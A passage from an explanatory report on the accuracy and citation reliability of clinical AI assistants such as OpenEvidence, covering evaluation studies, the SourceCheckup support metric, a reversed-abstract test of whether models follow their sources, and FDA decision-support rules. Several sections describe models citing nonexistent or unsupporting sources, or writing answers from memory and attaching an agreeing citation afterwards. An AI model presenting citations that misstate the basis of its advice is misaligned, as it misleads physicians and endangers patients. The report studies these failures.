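The accuracy of OpenEvidence is in dispute. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) did better than two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence objected that the general-purpose models could have learned the answers to public test questions during training, and it accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stands by the results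 and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

The objection about training is weaker for the part of the study that used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three blinded physicians assessed each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The criteria did not include whether the citations supported the answer. Ghassemi, the critic of model-internal explanations, told Spichak that this kind of ranking favours general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational.

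*First, do NOHARM* (2025) comes closer to measuring an effect on decisions. In a randomised crossover study, 101 physicians worked through clinical cases with and without AI help. In one condition, they could consult any tool they liked. OpenEvidence (2026) reports in a July press release that these physicians used its tool for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI tools combined for 19.8%, so they used no outside AI tool for more than half.

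The company reasonably treats physicians' choice to use OpenEvidence as a sign of trust. But physicians decided when to open it, and may have done so mainly for hard cases or quick look-ups, so comparing responses given with and without it would not show how it affected their decisions. Researchers would have to assign the tool at random to measure that effect.

There is even less evidence that these systems help patients. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough to claim that any of them improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, replied that nobody necessarily expects a reference work to do so. That comparison is too lenient, because these systems, unlike textbooks, write recommendations for individual patients.

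### Four ways a citation can fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. It counts a source's age under the third question, but outdated evidence deserves its own place because readers have to look for it differently. The woman with atrial fibrillation can illustrate all four failures. Suppose an assistant recommends the anticoagulant for her and cites a trial:

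| Failure | Example | How her physician could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The authors and journal sound right, but nobody ran the trial | Search for the title |
| The source does not support the claim | The answer says the drug prevents deaths, but the trial counted only strokes and bleeding | Read the results |
| The source supports the claim, but not for this patient | The trial excluded people with severe kidney disease, which she has | Compare her with the participants |
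| The source is outdated or better evidence contradicts it | A later, larger trial found that another drug prevents more strokes with less bleeding | Search for newer evidence |

The checks get harder further down the table. Software can do the first. The second and third require the physician to read the source, and the third also requires knowing the patient. Reading the source, however closely, will not reveal the fourth problem, because the old report is still an accurate account of what its trial found.

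Citations to sources that do not exist come mainly from language models that write references from memory. Some of ChatGPT's references in the UroBot comparison did not exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models without retrieval on ten topics in neurocritical care and found that the rate of invented references varied by topic. A tool that can cite only documents it has fetched should largely avoid this problem.

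However, the fetched papers may themselves cite research that doesn't exist, so an assistant could cite a real review for a claim based on an invented trial. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit published in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of 2.5 million biomedical papers. That is about one paper in 900, so the risk is small for now, but the rate has grown more than twelvefold since 2023.

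**A real source may not support the claim** it accompanies. In *Prompt matters*, two reviewers checked chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, which makes the penis curve. They recorded whether each source was real and whether it contained the cited information, and found every combination. Some real sources lacked the information, and some links led to the wrong source, but that source still contained it.

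**Sources that do not fit the patient** may still be accurate. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and told it where they worked. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers to searches from the US matched treatment guidelines better than answers to searches from elsewhere. A physician in Kenya might receive a correct quotation from an American guideline that assumes a test her hospital doesn't have. The study included only 80 evaluations, and the clinicians who rated the answers were also its authors.

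Outdated sources were a danger when chatbots relied only on their training. The paper on medical students gives the example of obsolete Covid-19 protocols. Searching a regularly updated database helps, but newer evidence isn't always better. A tool may label a small trial from this year "New Research" and leave out an older, much larger trial that contradicts it.

Physicians don't always check in a way that would catch these failures. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, some physicians relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling, while others were reassured by seeing which sources the tool had used. A reputable name makes it less likely that a source is invented or worthless, but it doesn't show whether the passage supports the claim or applies to the patient.

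### How SourceCheckup measures support

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, measured the second failure on a large scale. Their software, SourceCheckup, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes medical questions.
2. Each model under test answers them and gives its sources.
3. The software splits every answer into separate statements.
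4. A language model compares the statements with the text of the cited sources and decides whether the sources support them.

The method resembles atomic fact-checking, but it tests each statement against the sources the answer cites rather than guidelines the software looks up later. If the anticoagulant answer contains four statements and its sources support three, its statement-level score is 75%. The answer as a whole also counts as not fully supported, because one statement is unsupported.

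Researchers tested seven models on 800 questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the answers. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Doctors who independently assessed the results confirmed the pattern.

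An earlier preprint of the same work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), tested an older generation of models. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports the preprint's figures for GPT-4 with retrieval, which are almost identical to the later ones for GPT-4o. Citation support therefore seems to have improved little between the two models, although changes in the questions or the search tool could have hidden an improvement.

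GPT-4o's unsupported statements must have been concentrated in particular answers. If each answer had seven statements, and each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 8% of answers would be fully supported (0.7⁷), but just over half were. One irrelevant or broken link may have left several statements in an answer without support.

This makes spot checks more useful than the overall rate suggests. If answers are about equally long, roughly 60% of the statements in a faulty answer lack support. A physician who checks two of them at random has about an 84% chance of finding at least one that lacks support (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). She would still miss many answers with only one unsupported statement, which could be the one that gives the dose.

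An unsupported statement may still be true. For example, a model can state the correct dose but link to a page that doesn't mention it. This doesn't harm the patient, but the physician can't use the citation to verify the dose. Conversely, SourceCheckup would pass an answer that accurately cites a trial that is outdated or studied the wrong patients.

### Newer measurements

GPT-4o is several generations old, so its 30% is a poor estimate for today's assistants. Newer studies mostly measure something other than whether citations support the claims. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on real clinical questions. Without knowing which tool had written each answer, physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty and judged which was better on accuracy,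 clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

Spichak describes a preprint, apparently this one, in which OpenEvidence outperformed the general-purpose models. None of its authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians.

The design provides little evidence about citation support in any case. The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the physicians to see the text without its citations, so most had no citations to open when they judged source quality and verifiability. Comparing two answers also gives no error rate, because the better answer may still contain unsupported claims. When two physicians judged the same pair, they agreed about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if both had guessed.

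Running SourceCheckup on OpenEvidence and its current competitors would fill the gap. The questions should come from practice and focus on treatment, which is what physicians mostly ask about. Specialists could then judge whether the source for each supported statement fitted the patient and was still the best evidence.

### Whether the cited paper determined the answer

A citation can pass all four tests without having influenced the answer. A model may write the answer from memory and then cite a trial that happens to agree, as CORA may often have done on ordinary examination questions.

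If a new trial changes the evidence, an answer based on the retrieved papers should change too, but a model answering from memory may repeat the old recommendation and search for a paper that supports it.

Researchers can test which of the two a model relies on by altering the paper. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (2026) did this with 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 were instructed to classify each trial, in one word, as positive or not, with positive meaning it met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure.

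The researchers then reversed the reported result and changed as little else as possible. For instance, if an abstract stated that patients on a new drug lived significantly longer, the altered version would state that they did not. A model that recognised the trial and answered from memory would still classify it as positive. In a further version, the researchers added the original paper's DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication, to make the paper easier to recognise.

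| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Altered title and abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Altered title and abstract, original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The figures are accuracies, and in the last two rows an answer counts as right if it matches the altered result. All three models' answers matched the text almost every time, even when it contradicted the real result. With the DOI added, Gemini and Claude were each about one percentage point less accurate (two or three trials out of 250), which could be chance.

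GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the altered abstracts than with the real ones. A likely reason is that some real abstracts don't make clear which outcome was primary, whereas the altered ones had to state the reversed result plainly.

Given only the DOI, the models were somewhat more accurate than the 58.4% they would have scored by calling every trial positive, so they were using some information from their training. That information may have been about particular trials or only about the journal. The models did much better with titles, but that result is harder to interpret because some titles state the trial's result.

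This is encouraging for tools that cite literature, but the task was far easier than a clinical question. Each model received one abstract that usually stated the answer, and had to classify it. An assistant that advises on the woman's anticoagulant has to choose among several papers, weigh them and apply them to a patient none of them describes. Memory could influence that answer much more. The researchers also tested the models without retrieval, so the result doesn't show what OpenEvidence does with the papers it finds.

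A similar test would work on a complete assistant. Researchers could reverse the result of the trial it cites for the anticoagulant, leave the rest of its database unchanged and ask the question again. If it still recommended the drug and cited another trial, they could reverse that one too. If the assistant kept its recommendation after they had reversed the results of every supporting paper, it would be relying on what it learned in training, not on the papers in its database.

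The same result also points to a risk. The task required the models to accept invented results as readily as real ones, and they did. If a search returns a fraudulent or mistaken paper, a model that follows its sources closely may repeat the error with an accurate citation. The safest assistant would alert the physician when a paper conflicts with everything else on the subject.

### What US law requires clinicians to be able to review

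In the United States, the reasons a tool shows can affect whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that category and so from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria:

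- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, clinical studies or guidelines.
- It supports health professionals, not patients, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

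The first criterion keeps image-based tools, such as the melanoma and chest X-ray models, under device regulation however good their explanations are. The exclusion is more relevant to tools that work from records and literature. For example, the FDA lists software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed publications, which can qualify for the exclusion if it also meets the fourth criterion.

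Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's 2022 guidance on these criteria drew criticism. The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and a minor correction on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the revision relies on the same statutory framework. But under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against tools that give only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tools meet all the other criteria.

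One example in the guidance is a tool that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It passes the fourth criterion because it explains how it selected the studies, identifies their full reports, summarises the strength of each one and shows which studies best match the patient. It also explains the ranking and gives the drugs' warnings. A similar tool for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings.

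These requirements address several of the citation failures. A physician who has the full report can check whether it exists and supports the claim. A list of the best-matching studies helps her judge whether the claim applies to her patient. The FDA also suggests giving a guideline's date or version, which would help her notice when the guideline is old.

Literature alone is not enough, however. The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of validation studies. Such an account would have answered the doctors who wanted to know whether the GPT-3 prototype had been through clinical trials. The FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to the patient, such as how her details match a guideline's criteria. In one of its examples, a tool that suggests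 follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the professional can't tell which key variables influenced the recommendation.

That last demand is close to a request for feature attribution. The guidance does not require SHAP values or any other particular method, and developers may use another approach if it enables independent review. But it clearly calls for some information about the model as well as the medicine.

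The FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, citing automation bias and the professional's likely lack of time to review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, whereas one that estimates longer-term risk from ordinary patient data may not. A general assistant is harder to classify, since the same physician may ask it about both long-term stroke prevention and a patient in shock.

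The law's fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to make possible, not on what clinicians do with it. A tool could meet it even if few physicians opened the reports, or if physicians read the reports and wrongly judged that they supported the advice, as some did with CORA. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design works. A test that included wrong recommendations would be more informative than one that only measured whether users could find the sources.

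The word "basis" is also ambiguous. It could mean the evidence that justifies a recommendation or whatever produced the recommendation. Suppose an assistant recommends the anticoagulant from memory and attaches the trial report afterwards. By reading the report, the patient's physician can review the basis in the first sense but not the second. The FDA asks for the data, methods and key variables, which suggests that a list of references would not be enough.
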